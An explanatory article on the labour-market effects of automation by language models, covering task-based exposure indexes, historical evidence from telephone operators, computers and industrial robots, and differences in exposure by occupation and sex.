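# Who bears the first costs of automation by language models: occupations, demographic groups and political consequences

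## What it means for a job to be exposed, automated or lost

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people did before. It changed farms and factories first, and from the 1970s computers extended it to bookkeeping, filing and other office work that follows fixed rules. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large collections of text and produce text or computer code on request. They extend automation to drafting, summarising, programming and giving advice, which take up much of the day in many office jobs. Economists disagree about which workers this will harm first and how badly, and political scientists ask whether those workers will turn against the technology. Some of the disagreement arises because people often use the word "automated" for a job that a model could partly do, a job that a model is partly doing and a job that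 no longer exists.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Most research on the subject breaks jobs down into tasks. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist, who reads scans but also talks to patients, confers with other doctors and manages staff. The US Department of Labor's O*NET database lists 18,796 tasks across 1,016 occupations, including 17 tasks for software developers.

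The approach goes back to Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. Economists already knew that firms and industries that adopted computers also came to employ more graduates, but this correlation needed an explanation. They reasoned that because a computer carries out explicit instructions, it replaces people in "routine" tasks, those that a programmer can specify completely in advance. It also makes people more productive at "nonroutine" tasks that use cheap calculation and fast searches, such as solving unfamiliar problems or doing legal research.

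To test this, Autor and colleagues matched US census and survey data for 1960 to 1998 with official descriptions of each job's tasks. From the 1970s the economy used less labour for routine tasks and more for nonroutine thinking and communication. The shift was concentrated in industries that computerised quickly, but appeared among workers at every level of education. Their model could explain about 60% of the rise in relative demand for graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that came from changes within occupations that kept the same name, which a count of job titles would miss.

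Language models have moved the line between routine and nonroutine tasks. In 2003 very few programs could draw inferences, solve new problems or form a persuasive argument, and even reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque counted as nonroutine, because programs needed explicit rules. Autor and Thompson point out that modern AI learns from examples instead, so it can acquire skills that people have but cannot spell out. This changes which workers are at risk, but jobs can still be analysed by breaking them into tasks.

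### Exposure and use

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could do or speed up. Researchers score the tasks one at a time, with a written rubric or a simulation, and add up the scores for each occupation. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, simulated workers doing their tasks with a chatbot's help. They estimated that the models available then could save substantial time on at least half the tasks in 47% of US occupations. But Anthropic's usage records showed little use of its model Claude for 79% of the tasks with large predicted savings. Privacy rules and companies' closed internal systems were among the main obstacles.

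People use language models in one of two ways. In automating use, the model completes the task with little human input. In complementary use, which some sources call "augmentative", it helps a person who still does the task. For example, a translator who sends off a model's draft unread is automating the task, while one who asks for five versions of an awkward sentence is using the model as a complement. An exposure score cannot show which use occurs, since the same task may be done in either way.

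Whether a model is used to automate tasks or to complement a worker also doesn't determine what happens to the job. Automating use may free the worker for better work. Complementary use may let four people do the work of five, and the employer may then keep only four. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, conclude that exposure is at best often necessary for job loss and never sufficient. Researchers can use high exposure to decide which jobs to examine, but to forecast what will happen to those jobs, they must also account for how employers and customers respond.

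### Three effects on the demand for labour

The standard account comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), which builds on the task approach. When machines take over tasks, the need for labour in those tasks falls, which is the displacement effect. Automation also has a productivity effect. It makes output cheaper to produce, so customers may buy more, in which case the producer needs more labour for the tasks that machines have not taken. Finally, technology creates new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines, which is called the reinstatement effect. The overall change in demand for labour depends on the relative size of these three effects.

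The displacement effect concerns tasks, whereas a worker is displaced only when they lose an existing job because a machine has taken over its tasks. A technology can have a large displacement effect in an occupation without displacing any workers if the other two effects are strong enough.

New tasks are the hardest part to forecast because nobody can list them in advance. US statistical agencies did not recognise web designer as a job before 1990, or data scientist before 2018. New work also tends to pay a premium because the skills it needs are scarce, according to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*. But the people who get it are usually not the people who lost the old work. Autor and Thompson note that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers. Reinstatement, the creation of new tasks, can therefore restore total employment without helping the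 workers who lost out first, so employment totals are a poor guide to who is harmed.

### How demand decides the number of jobs

A small calculation shows how much depends on customers. Suppose an occupation employs 100 people, and a new tool cuts the labour needed for each unit of output by 30%. Suppose also that competition forces the price down in the same proportion, to 70% of its old level. How much more customers then buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*: roughly, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. With a constant elasticity, sales rise to 0.7^(−e) times their old level. Each unit needs 0.7 times the old labour, so employment becomes 100 × 0.7 × 0.7^(−e), or

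100 × 0.7^(1−e).

| Price elasticity of demand | Output (before: 100) | People employed (before: 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 84 |
| 1 | 143 | 100 |
| 2 | 204 | 143 |

The same tool can remove 30 jobs or add 43, depending on the elasticity of demand. The turning point at an elasticity of 1 comes from Bessen's model in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), in which the price equals the wage divided by output per worker. His estimates for American manufacturing suggest that an industry can cross that point over its lifetime. He put the elasticity for cotton cloth at 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995; for steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982. When cloth was expensive, a lower price opened up new uses, such as curtains for households that could previously afford only clothes. Once most people had all the cloth they wanted, further labour savings reduced employment.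 Employment in textiles, steel and cars rose for decades alongside rapid gains in productivity and then fell.

The effect on employment depends heavily on the assumption that the price falls by the full 30%. If labour is only half the cost of the product, a 30% saving in labour lowers the price by 15%. Even with an elasticity of 2, employment then falls to about 97 instead of rising to 143. If the firm keeps the whole saving as profit, 30 of the 100 jobs are lost whatever the elasticity.

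Bessen's argument also requires that people still do part of the work. If machines do all of it, more demand for the product doesn't create demand for workers. He found that full automation had been rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, only elevator operators had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. He expected automation to stay mostly partial for another ten or twenty years, but his reason was that the AI of his day failed badly at many human tasks, and language models have since weakened that reason.

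### Which tasks go

The calculation treats all labour in an occupation as alike. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) argues that the effect of automation also depends on whether machines do the difficult tasks or the easy ones. In its model, a worker must be able to do every task in the job that machines do not do, so the hardest remaining task determines who qualifies. If a machine does the hardest task, more people qualify, and competition among them lowers pay while employment in the occupation grows. Automating the simple tasks leaves more demanding work, so fewer people qualify and those who do can earn more.

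Their leading example is two clerical occupations that computers transformed between 1980 and 2018. Software took over the basic bookkeeping of accounting clerks, leaving them to resolve discrepancies and solve problems. The number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost their more skilled work, such as calculating prices and tracking stock, and kept the counting and shelving. The number of inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

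Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 US occupations. They measured the expertise in a task by the vocabulary of its official description, reasoning that specialised tasks are described with rare words from a particular field. When the expertise required by an occupation rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by about 18% and employment tended to fall. In contrast, employment rose or fell with the number of tasks in an occupation.

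The two authors acknowledge a rival explanation for what happened to the accounting clerks. Businesses may have needed only a limited amount of bookkeeping, which fewer people could do as productivity rose. Their model excludes this by assuming an elasticity of demand above 1. Weak demand alone would normally lower pay as well, which supports their account but does not rule out a mixture of the two. The wage figures also compare different people. A clerk who lost her job in 1995 did not receive the 39% rise, and many of the inventory clerks of 2018 may have taken the job because it was better than their previous one.

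The same language model capability can therefore help one worker and hurt another. Proofreading is a chore for a professor but a skilled part of an editorial assistant's job, so a model that proofreads well saves the professor time and takes over some of the skilled work the assistant is paid to do.

### When a job comes apart

The effect of automating a task also depends on whether the employer can separate it from the rest of the job. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, write that "labor markets price jobs, not tasks". In a weak bundle, the employer can give one task to the machine and keep a person for a narrower job, and employment falls if demand for the product is inelastic enough. In a strong bundle, the tasks depend on one another, so the person stays and the machine improves their work. The usual example of a strong bundle is radiology. Geoffrey Hinton, a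 pioneer of neural networks, warned in 2016 that AI would displace radiologists, but a talk summary from Princeton BCF, the university's finance centre, reports record hiring and pay among the highest of any specialty.

The economist Joshua Gans adds a reason why the remaining work can become more valuable. Workers have limited attention, and if software takes over scheduling or document review, they can give more of it to negotiation or legal strategy. But Gans grants in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that a lawyer relieved of 90% of her work might also find there is less work for lawyers. A firm may also redraw the job, merging what is left with another role or dividing it among specialists.

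A job can disappear even if no machine does all of it. According to *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026), this usually happens when the remaining tasks become too few or too irregular to justify a dedicated post, and the employer gives them to someone else.

### What a worker can lose

Layoffs are the most visible cost. Workers who lose a job involuntarily can earn less for more than a decade, and Manning and Aguirre review research that links job loss to worse health and earlier death. Employers' records show that a job ended but seldom why, and household surveys can later identify laid-off workers who are still out of work.

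A firm can also shrink without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who leave. Applicants, many of them young, then lose out. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that this can happen even where a strong bundle protects the senior job, because the firm keeps that job and cuts the less expert one whose task was automated. Layoff counts don't include these applicants, so researchers have to infer the loss from a fall in hiring, like the one some payroll studies report for entry-level jobs. Graduates who entered the labour market during past recessions suffered lasting losses in pay, so missing out on an entry-level job can also reduce later pay.

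Other workers keep their jobs and earn less. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, model workers with different mixes of skills and find that changes in the content of jobs have large and very uneven effects on earnings, apart from job loss. Researchers can see these effects in payroll data if the data follow the same person over time. An occupation's average wage can mislead because it rises when the lowest-paid workers leave. Freelancers do not appear in payroll data, and they may earn less because they get fewer commissions. Researchers can see that in records from hiring platforms but not in logs of chatbot conversations, as Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, caution about the ChatGPT data in their own study.

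A job can also get worse while its wage stays the same. An employer may demand more output in the time AI saves, or the working day may grow longer without a change in contracted hours. In a model of labour contracts, Fahn finds that AI can lower both wages and workers' welfare, and that workers free to adopt it on their own may do so even when this leaves both them and their employer worse off. Most of these changes don't appear in payroll records, and Gans recommends asking workers directly about the intensity of their work and their well-being.

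## Who paid for earlier waves of automation

Few studies of automation observe both the workers who lose their jobs and the applicants who would have been hired later. Researchers can compare the two groups in the case of American telephone exchanges, because the census recorded women's occupations before and after each city mechanised its exchanges. Later evidence on computers and industrial robots covers many more occupations but separates the two groups less clearly.

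### Telephone operators, 1920 to 1940

In the early twentieth century, an operator connected each telephone call by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, hired almost only young, white, American-born women for this work, and it did not hire Black operators until after 1940. By the early 1920s it was the largest employer in the United States. Operators earned about as much as typists, and some former operators recalled that the job paid better than factory work. Dial telephones then let customers connect local calls themselves. Smaller cities usually switched to dial all at once, and similar cities often switched years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, ten miles away, did not switch until 1939.

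Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, dated these switches from AT&T records and local newspapers. Their main sample has 2,846 cities with at most 100,000 inhabitants in 1920, of which 261 switched by 1940. They compared changes in cities that had switched with changes in cities that had not (difference-in-differences). After a city switched, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50% to 80%. These jobs made up only about 2% of employment for young white American-born women, but as many as 40% of operators left each year, so far more women worked as operators at some point than at any one time. The switch may have closed off an entry-level job for 10% to 15% of the cohorts in which operating was most common.

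Most of this is not visible in the national total. The telephone industry employed 182,000 operators in 1930 and still employed 153,000 in 1940, because the network was growing and many exchanges remained manual. Over the same decade the share of operators aged 16 to 25 fell from 59% to 28%. Long-distance and emergency calls still needed operators, and companies preferred experienced women for that work.

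#### Operators already in post

Women usually changed their surname at marriage, which made them hard to follow from one census to the next. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this with family trees that users had built on the genealogy site FamilySearch. They traced about 27,000 operators over ten years and matched most of them to working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhood. They could trace only about one operator in six, so they weighted the sample to resemble all operators.

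Telephone operators whose city switched to dial were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators ten years later. Women over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all, while the effect on younger women's employment was smaller and less certain. Many operators would have left work within ten years anyway, which limits the average effect, but the loss was much more serious for women who had made a career of the job.

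Those who still worked were about 10 percentage points more likely than operators in cities that kept manual exchanges to have moved to a lower-paid occupation, and the typical pay of their occupations was about 5% lower. The census did not ask about wages until 1940, so these figures use women's median pay in each occupation that year and miss any pay cut within an occupation. A 1933 report by the US Women's Bureau covers 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later 51 had jobs, 18 of them back with the telephone company. Many had spent time unemployed and then earned less.

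#### The next cohort

Young women who reached working age after the switch were about as likely to have a job as those who reached it before. Their employment rate changed by an estimated 0.03 percentage points (standard error 0.43), though the estimate is not precise enough to rule out a small fall. They did not stay in school longer or marry more often.

Young women did take different jobs. Among those in work, the share employed as telephone operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists, stenographers or secretaries rose by 0.5 points. Women aged 21 to 25 took both kinds of job, and the average pay of their occupations hardly changed. Those aged 16 to 20 went mainly into restaurants, and the average pay of their occupations fell by about 2%. The youngest entrants therefore lost out too, although much less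 than older operators.

Feigenbaum and Gross found that most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, as when a doctor hires a stenographer to take notes on patients. They conclude that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire, which fits the reinstatement effect. Cheaper telephone calls do not explain the growth in other jobs, since companies typically raised their rates when a city switched. The evidence for new uses is indirect, however, and the wage data cannot exclude a 10% change in either direction, so employers may also have hired more women because they could pay them less.

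The recovery also depended on where a woman lived. In the cities hit hardest at the start of the Great Depression, employment among young women fell after the switch. Manufacturing cities also adjusted less well, probably because factories there mostly hired men.

### Computers and routine work

Secretarial work, which had employed some of the women who might otherwise have become operators, was among the occupations that computers changed most from the 1980s. Computers took over typing, filing and bookkeeping in offices and repetitive machine work in factories, routine tasks that were common in jobs in the middle of the pay scale. Programmers could not reduce the work of lower-paid cleaners, carers and waiters to rules, nor could they do so for much professional and managerial work.

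As a result, middle-paid jobs shrank as a share of employment while low-paid and high-paid jobs grew. Economists call this polarisation. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) summarises the research on routine work as finding the highest exposure in middle-skill occupations.

Both sexes lost middle-paid work, but women lost mainly clerical jobs and men mainly production jobs. As more women gained degrees, women's employment shifted mostly from clerical work into better-paid professional and managerial jobs. The shift for men was split more evenly between better-paid and worse-paid work, and a growing share of men without degrees had no job. These trends are differences between generations, so a typist who lost her job at 50 gained nothing when younger women became lawyers. Imports and offshoring, as well as computers, reduced production work.

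In an earlier version of their paper, Feigenbaum and Gross reviewed studies of occupations that declined because of technology. Workers generally lost earnings and employment, but younger or lower-skilled workers lost more, so the older operators' losses do not establish a general rule about age. Results also varied within office work, where the pay of the accounting and inventory clerks moved in opposite directions.

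Computers did not depress whole regions as robots later did. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared areas by how much their industries had invested in information technology. Employment and wages grew, if anything, slightly faster where investment was higher. These are averages across everyone in an area, so clerks there could still have suffered heavy losses.

### Industrial robots

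An industrial robot is a programmable machine that can do several manual tasks, such as welding, painting and packing, without a human operator. Between 1993 and 2007 the United States added about one robot for every thousand workers. The car industry has 38% of all robots, and electronics another 15%.

Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each area's exposure to robots from two facts that don't depend on how local firms fared after 1990: which industries employed its people before robots spread, and how quickly the same industries adopted robots in European countries that were ahead of the US. For example, if 10% of an area's workers make cars, and carmakers add 20 robots per thousand workers, the car industry adds about two robots per thousand workers to the area's exposure. Directly comparing places with many and few robots could mislead, because firms may buy robots when they are already in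 trouble.

They applied this measure to 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people with a job by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77%, relative to less exposed areas. The fall in employment is equivalent to about six jobs lost per robot. The most exposed areas had not been declining faster than others between 1970 and 1990, which makes it less likely that firms installed robots where work was already disappearing. The results also held when the researchers excluded the most exposed 1% of areas, which were centers of the car industry.

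#### Who lost from robots

The largest job losses were among machinists, assemblers, welders and people who move materials. In the main estimates, the share of men with a job fell by 0.57 percentage points for each additional robot per thousand workers, compared with 0.34 for women. Men's losses were concentrated in manufacturing, while women lost more jobs outside it, in line with a wider fall in jobs in shops and personal services, which had fewer customers with money to spend.

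Employment and wages fell for people at every level of education up to a bachelor's or professional degree. Workers with a master's degree or doctorate did not gain, which surprised Acemoglu and Restrepo. Among workers without a college degree, wages fell up to the 85th percentile of the pay scale, while among graduates they clearly fell only up to about the 15th percentile.

About three-quarters of the additional people without a job stopped looking for one. Claims for retirement and disability benefits rose, which suggests that some older workers left the workforce permanently, although the main estimates do not break the losses down by age.

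The losses depended heavily on where people lived. Detroit was the most exposed area, with about nine more robots per thousand workers than West Palm Beach, Florida, one of the least exposed. Few people seem to have moved away in response, and house prices and rents fell, so some homeowners with no connection to a factory also lost money. Other researchers have linked regional exposure to robots with election results.

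The national losses in jobs and wages were smaller than the local figures imply. Robots make goods cheaper for buyers everywhere, and shareholders in other areas receive some of the profits. When Acemoglu and Restrepo used an economic model to include these gains, the estimated fall in the share of people with a job shrank from 0.39 to 0.2 percentage points (about 400,000 jobs), and the estimated fall in wages shrank from 0.77% to 0.42%. They urge more caution about these national figures, which depend on assumptions such as a 30% cost saving from each use of robots. They also estimate that imports from China reduced local employment about two and a half times as much as robots did.

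#### Why a cross-country study found something different

Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, used the same source for robot numbers but compared industries across 17 countries. Acemoglu and Restrepo summarise the results as showing that robots raised productivity and wages but reduced the employment of low-skilled workers. Graetz and Michaels found no significant fall in total employment.

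The studies disagree partly because they can detect different job losses. A study of industries can show whether carmakers that adopted robots employed fewer people than other manufacturers. It is poorly suited to detecting the job loss of a waitress whose customers stopped eating out after a carmaker dismissed them, which a study of local areas would include. This matters because, in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, about two-thirds of the local fall in demand for labour came from businesses that serve local customers.

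The wage results may differ because average wages rise when the lowest-paid workers leave employment. Acemoglu and Restrepo reduced this problem by tracking wages within 250 groups defined by age, sex, education and race. Graetz and Michaels found a fall in low-skilled employment, which could have raised average wages in this way, although productivity gains could also have raised them.

Neither point fully reconciles the studies. American industries that adopted more robots also had lower employment, so the choice between comparing industries and comparing areas cannot fully explain the difference. The country may also matter, since unions, employment law and export markets affect what a firm does with the money it saves. Both studies compare places or industries that have more robots with those that have fewer, and neither directly measures what national employment would have been without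 robots. Both find that low-skilled workers lost, and they differ mainly on whether other workers gained enough to make up for it.

### One measure for robots, software and AI

The studies above use different data and methods, which makes it hard to compare the technologies. Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, applied a single method to robots, software and AI. He measured how much the text of each technology's patents overlaps with official descriptions of job tasks. If many robot patents describe machines that weld metal parts, for example, an occupation that involves welding gets a high score for robots.

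Low-wage jobs score highest for exposure to robots and middle-wage jobs for exposure to software, which broadly matches the historical evidence. High-wage, nonroutine jobs score highest for exposure to AI. Webb also checked the method against the past and found that employment and wages had declined in the occupations most exposed to software and robots.

He then used the size of those declines to project the effects of AI, assuming that AI would replace workers as the earlier technologies had. This is the weakest step, because a patent describes what an inventor wants a machine to do, and an employer may never buy the machine or may use it to help the worker. Earlier technologies reduced employment in the jobs they matched, but AI could complement highly paid workers more often than robots complemented welders.

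The Brookings report *What jobs are affected by AI* used Webb's scores to study the wider labour market. It found that better-educated white-collar workers were among the most exposed to AI, but so were production workers, as Kearns reported in *Watch Out Finance, Business, Tech Workers. Artificial Intelligence Is Coming* (2019). The scores predate ChatGPT by three years and are based on the AI described in patents of the time, so they do not measure exposure to language models.

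The table covers only the three historical waves. Its entries for computers describe broad changes in employment, while those for telephones and robots come from comparisons between more and less affected places.

| Wave | Main losers | Where losses were greatest |
|---|---|---|
| Dial telephones, 1920–1940 | Women already working as operators, especially those over 25; the youngest entrants took somewhat lower-paid jobs | Cities that switched to dial, especially those hit hardest by the Depression |
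| Computers, from the 1980s | Middle-paid workers in routine jobs: mostly women in clerical work, mostly men in production | Routine occupations, more than particular regions |
| Industrial robots, 1990–2007 | Factory workers, especially men and people without a college degree | Areas dependent on car making and other heavily robotised industries, such as Detroit |

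## Scores of which tasks language models could do

Webb's patent scores do not cover language models, but in 2023 researchers began scoring tasks by whether these models could do them. Most of the indexes give desk work high scores and manual work low ones. Their results differ on whether women's jobs are more exposed than men's, mainly because they measure different things.

### Scoring tasks by the time a model saves

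Many later studies rely on the scores of Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The version of O*NET they used listed 19,265 tasks, and their test was whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for a task without lowering the quality. Quality counts as equal if whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Each task goes into one of three categories:

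- No exposure (E0): the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- Direct exposure (E1): a person with access to the model alone, through a chat window, could do the task in half the time or less.
- Exposure with added software (E2): the model alone would not halve the time, but software that developers could build on top of it would. Tools that generate images also count here.

Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because it was easy for raters to apply and because they expected firms to adopt the technology first where it saved a lot of time. They themselves labelled the activities that clearly needed physical work or dexterity, and contractors experienced in reviewing the output of OpenAI's models labelled the rest. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, separately rated all the tasks.

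Three summary measures turn these labels into a score for each occupation. The lowest, α (alpha), is the share of tasks in E1. The highest, ζ (zeta), is the share in E1 or E2. Between them is β (beta), which gives E2 tasks half weight because somebody still has to build and install the software. Take an occupation with ten tasks, of which three are directly exposed, four are exposed with added software and three are not exposed at all:

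α = 3/10 = 0.3

β = (3 + 0.5 × 4)/10 = 0.5

ζ = (3 + 4)/10 = 0.7

A worker in a job with a β of 0.5 can save less than half her time. If the worker spends equal time on each task and a chatbot exactly halves the time for the three E1 tasks, she saves 15% of her working day. With the added software as well, she saves 35%. A job made up of ten E2 tasks would also have a β of 0.5, although a chatbot alone would not halve the time for any of them.

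In some calculations, the researchers gave tasks labeled "core" in O*NET twice the weight of "supplemental" ones. If the three directly exposed tasks in the example are supplemental and the other seven are core, α falls from 0.3 to 0.18 and β from 0.5 to 0.41.

In the best-known results, which use β, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. According to the human raters, only 3% of workers had over half their tasks exposed to the model alone, but up to 49% did when all possible added software was included.

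### Which occupations score high

Survey researchers had the highest β score from human raters (0.84), followed by writers, interpreters and translators, and public relations specialists, all above 0.8. GPT-4 rated mathematicians, court reporters, proofreaders and correspondence clerks near the top. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) averaged the scores within broad occupational groups. Computer and mathematical occupations had the highest average, 0.741, and construction and extraction the lowest, 0.069. Dishwashers, meat packers and pile driver operators scored zero.

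Exposure generally rises with pay and with the preparation a job requires, but levels off at the top. The table gives the human raters' average scores.

| Preparation needed | Example occupations | α | β | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | Dishwashers, food preparation workers | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 3 to 12 months | Customer service representatives, bank tellers | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
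| 1 to 2 years | Electricians, medical assistants | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 2 to 4 years | Graphic designers, database administrators | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Over 4 years | Lawyers, pharmacists | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

Jobs that usually require a bachelor's degree or higher score above those that require no formal qualification, and people with some college education but no degree also have high exposure. Exposure tends to rise with pay, though many low-paid occupations are also highly exposed. Skilled trades are the clearest exception to this link. Occupations entered through an apprenticeship have a median income of $55,995 and an average β of only 0.04, compared with $33,370 and 0.21 for those that need only short on-the-job training.

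Eloundou and colleagues also found that exposure tended to be higher in occupations that need writing and programming skills, and lower in those that need science and critical thinking. A later review, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), also placed analytical and scientific work among the less exposed for now. But Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scored tasks on features that should make them easier or harder for any AI, such as how much digital training data exists, rather than on what current models could do. His index ranks science, engineering and management as the most exposed. Scientific work may therefore have seemed safe more because of the limits of early models than because of any lasting feature of the work.

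### The ILO index

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, published its first index in 2023. For the 2025 revision, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues surveyed 1,640 employed people in Poland about 2,861 tasks (*Generative AI and Jobs*, 2025). Each person rated tasks from their own broad occupational group, so the scores reflect some knowledge of the work, which Eloundou's raters often lacked. Experts reviewed a large sample of the ratings, and language models reconciled the two sets of scores. The researchers then used these scores as examples for a model that predicted scores for the 3,265 tasks in the international classification of occupations.

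A task's score runs from 0, if generative AI cannot do it, to 1, if generative AI can do all of it. This score comes closer to measuring how much of a task AI could automate than the time-saving test does, since a task can pass that test even if a person still does half the work.

The index classifies an occupation by the average of its task scores, μ, and by their standard deviation, σ, which measures how far the scores typically lie from the average.

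| Category | Average score | Condition on the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient 4 (highest exposure) | 0.6 or more | μ − σ is at least 0.5 |
| Gradient 3 | 0.5 to below 0.6 | μ + σ is at least 0.5 |
| Gradient 2 | 0.4 to below 0.5 | μ + σ is at least 0.5 |
| Gradient 1 | Below 0.4 | μ + σ is at least 0.5 |

Occupations that meet none of these conditions have minimal exposure or none. The spread matters because a job with a low average score can still include some tasks that AI does well. Suppose every task in one job scores 0.35, while in another job half the tasks score 0.1 and half score 0.6. Both jobs average 0.35, but the first has no spread and counts as not exposed, while the second has a standard deviation of 0.25, so its μ + σ is 0.6 and it belongs in Gradient 1.

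At the top of the scale, a wide spread has the opposite effect. A job with an average of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.1 qualifies for Gradient 4 because nearly all its tasks score high. In the other gradients, some tasks still need people, which protects the job against full automation, but Gmyrek and colleagues warn that employers may need fewer workers to do those tasks.

Only 13 occupations are in Gradient 4, and most are clerical, including typists, data entry clerks, bookkeeping clerks and general office clerks. They employ 3.3% of the world's workers (4.7% of employed women and 2.4% of employed men). About a quarter of all workers are in one of the four gradients, and the share is much higher in rich countries than in poor ones.

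The 2025 revision lowered the average scores of clerical jobs. Some tasks, such as taking meeting notes and scheduling appointments, had scored as high as 0.9 in 2023, but two years of experience showed that many still took substantial human effort. Scores rose for web developers, database specialists and some financial occupations because models had learned to handle images, audio and video and to carry out multi-step tasks.

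In March 2026 the ILO published a brief on what the index implies for women. It classed 29% of female-dominated occupations as exposed, compared with 16% of male-dominated ones. In the highest-risk categories the figures were 16% and 3%, a ratio of more than five to one, compared with less than two to one for exposure of any kind. These are shares of occupations, so they do not mean that 29% of women have exposed jobs. The brief attributes the gap mainly to the large number of women who work as secretaries, receptionists and payroll clerks, while more men work in construction, manufacturing and manual trades.

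Whether women are more exposed than men depends on which jobs women hold. Women are more exposed than men in most of the 138 countries compared in *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), but less exposed in some places where many women farm. *The Privilege of Exposure* (2026), a study of Indian graduates that uses the ILO scores, found that upper-caste women were 0.21 standard deviations less exposed than upper-caste men, because many of the women worked in teaching and health.

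### An index of abilities

Before ChatGPT was released, the economists Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans scored the abilities that a job requires, such as understanding speech or handling small objects, instead of its tasks. They measured how closely each ability relates to things AI can do, such as recognising images or modelling language. An occupation's score is an average across abilities, with more weight on those the job needs most.

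Suppose written expression scores 0.9 for its relation to AI and arm strength scores 0.1. A job that needs only these two abilities, and needs written expression twice as much as arm strength, scores (2 × 0.9 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.63. The actual index uses many more abilities and its own scale.

Abilities are easier to compare across occupations than thousands of separate tasks, but they describe people's work less directly. A judge and a proofreader both need to read closely, yet an employer could hand over most of the proofreader's work to a language model and very little of the judge's.

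In 2023 Felten and colleagues adjusted the index for generative AI. Gmyrek and colleagues object that the change hardly altered which occupations scored high, and that the index still could not isolate generative AI. Eloundou and colleagues found that the original index had little relation to their own scores once they accounted for other measures of automation. Two indexes of "AI exposure" can therefore rank the same jobs quite differently.

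### Whether women are more exposed than men

The OECD's *Algorithm and Eve* measured a job's exposure by how much the abilities it needs overlap with those of AI. It used 2022 data for 22 countries, nearly all of them European, and found that men and women were about equally exposed overall.

The averages are similar but come from different jobs. The most exposed occupations included technology professionals, chief executives and science and engineering professionals, all less than 35% female. Clerical jobs, many of them held by women without a degree, also scored high. An engineer and a typist can therefore contribute equally to the average, although the ILO places only the typist's occupation in its highest category.

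Cerquitelli (2026), in *When AI Enters the Workplace, Who Faces Greater Risks?*, scored exposure to language models separately from exposure to AI in general. Exposure to language models was higher in female-dominated occupations, while exposure to AI in general was more concentrated in male-dominated ones. This accounts for much of the conflict between the ILO and OECD measures. The ILO index covers only generative AI and excludes uses such as image recognition in factories, while the OECD's measure includes technologies that matter more to engineers than to secretaries.

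Cerquitelli also found that exposure among male-dominated occupations was highest in skilled, well-paid work, while among female-dominated ones it was about the same at every level of skill and pay. Low-paid women are therefore more likely than low-paid men to have an exposed job. She infers from other research that these women may face more automation and lower wages, but exposure scores alone cannot establish that.

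Exposure to robotics shows the reverse pattern. According to *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026), it falls as the share of women in an occupation rises. A claim that automation threatens one sex more than the other therefore means little unless it specifies the technology.

The type of AI probably explains only part of the disagreement. If adjusting an ability-based index for generative AI barely changes its ranking, some of the disagreement must come from scoring abilities instead of tasks. How researchers count people also matters. *A Gender Lens on Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Cazzaniga, Panton and colleagues, 2025) compared the shares of women and men who work in exposed occupations. The share was higher for women in most of the six economies studied, even though the paper covered AI in general. The ILO result is more relevant to language models and clerical work, but it does not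 show that women have lost more jobs.

### What the scores leave out about age and individual workers

The scores can't show how exposure differs by age within an occupation, because everyone in it has the same score. A newly hired programmer and a colleague with thirty years' experience count as equally exposed, even if the firm could much more easily do without the new recruit. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) compared occupations and found that workers in the most exposed ones were more likely to be older, female, better educated and higher-paid. It used observed exposure, which counts only tasks for which people already use the company's models at work. Young people could still be harmed more than older workers if firms respond to automation by hiring fewer beginners.

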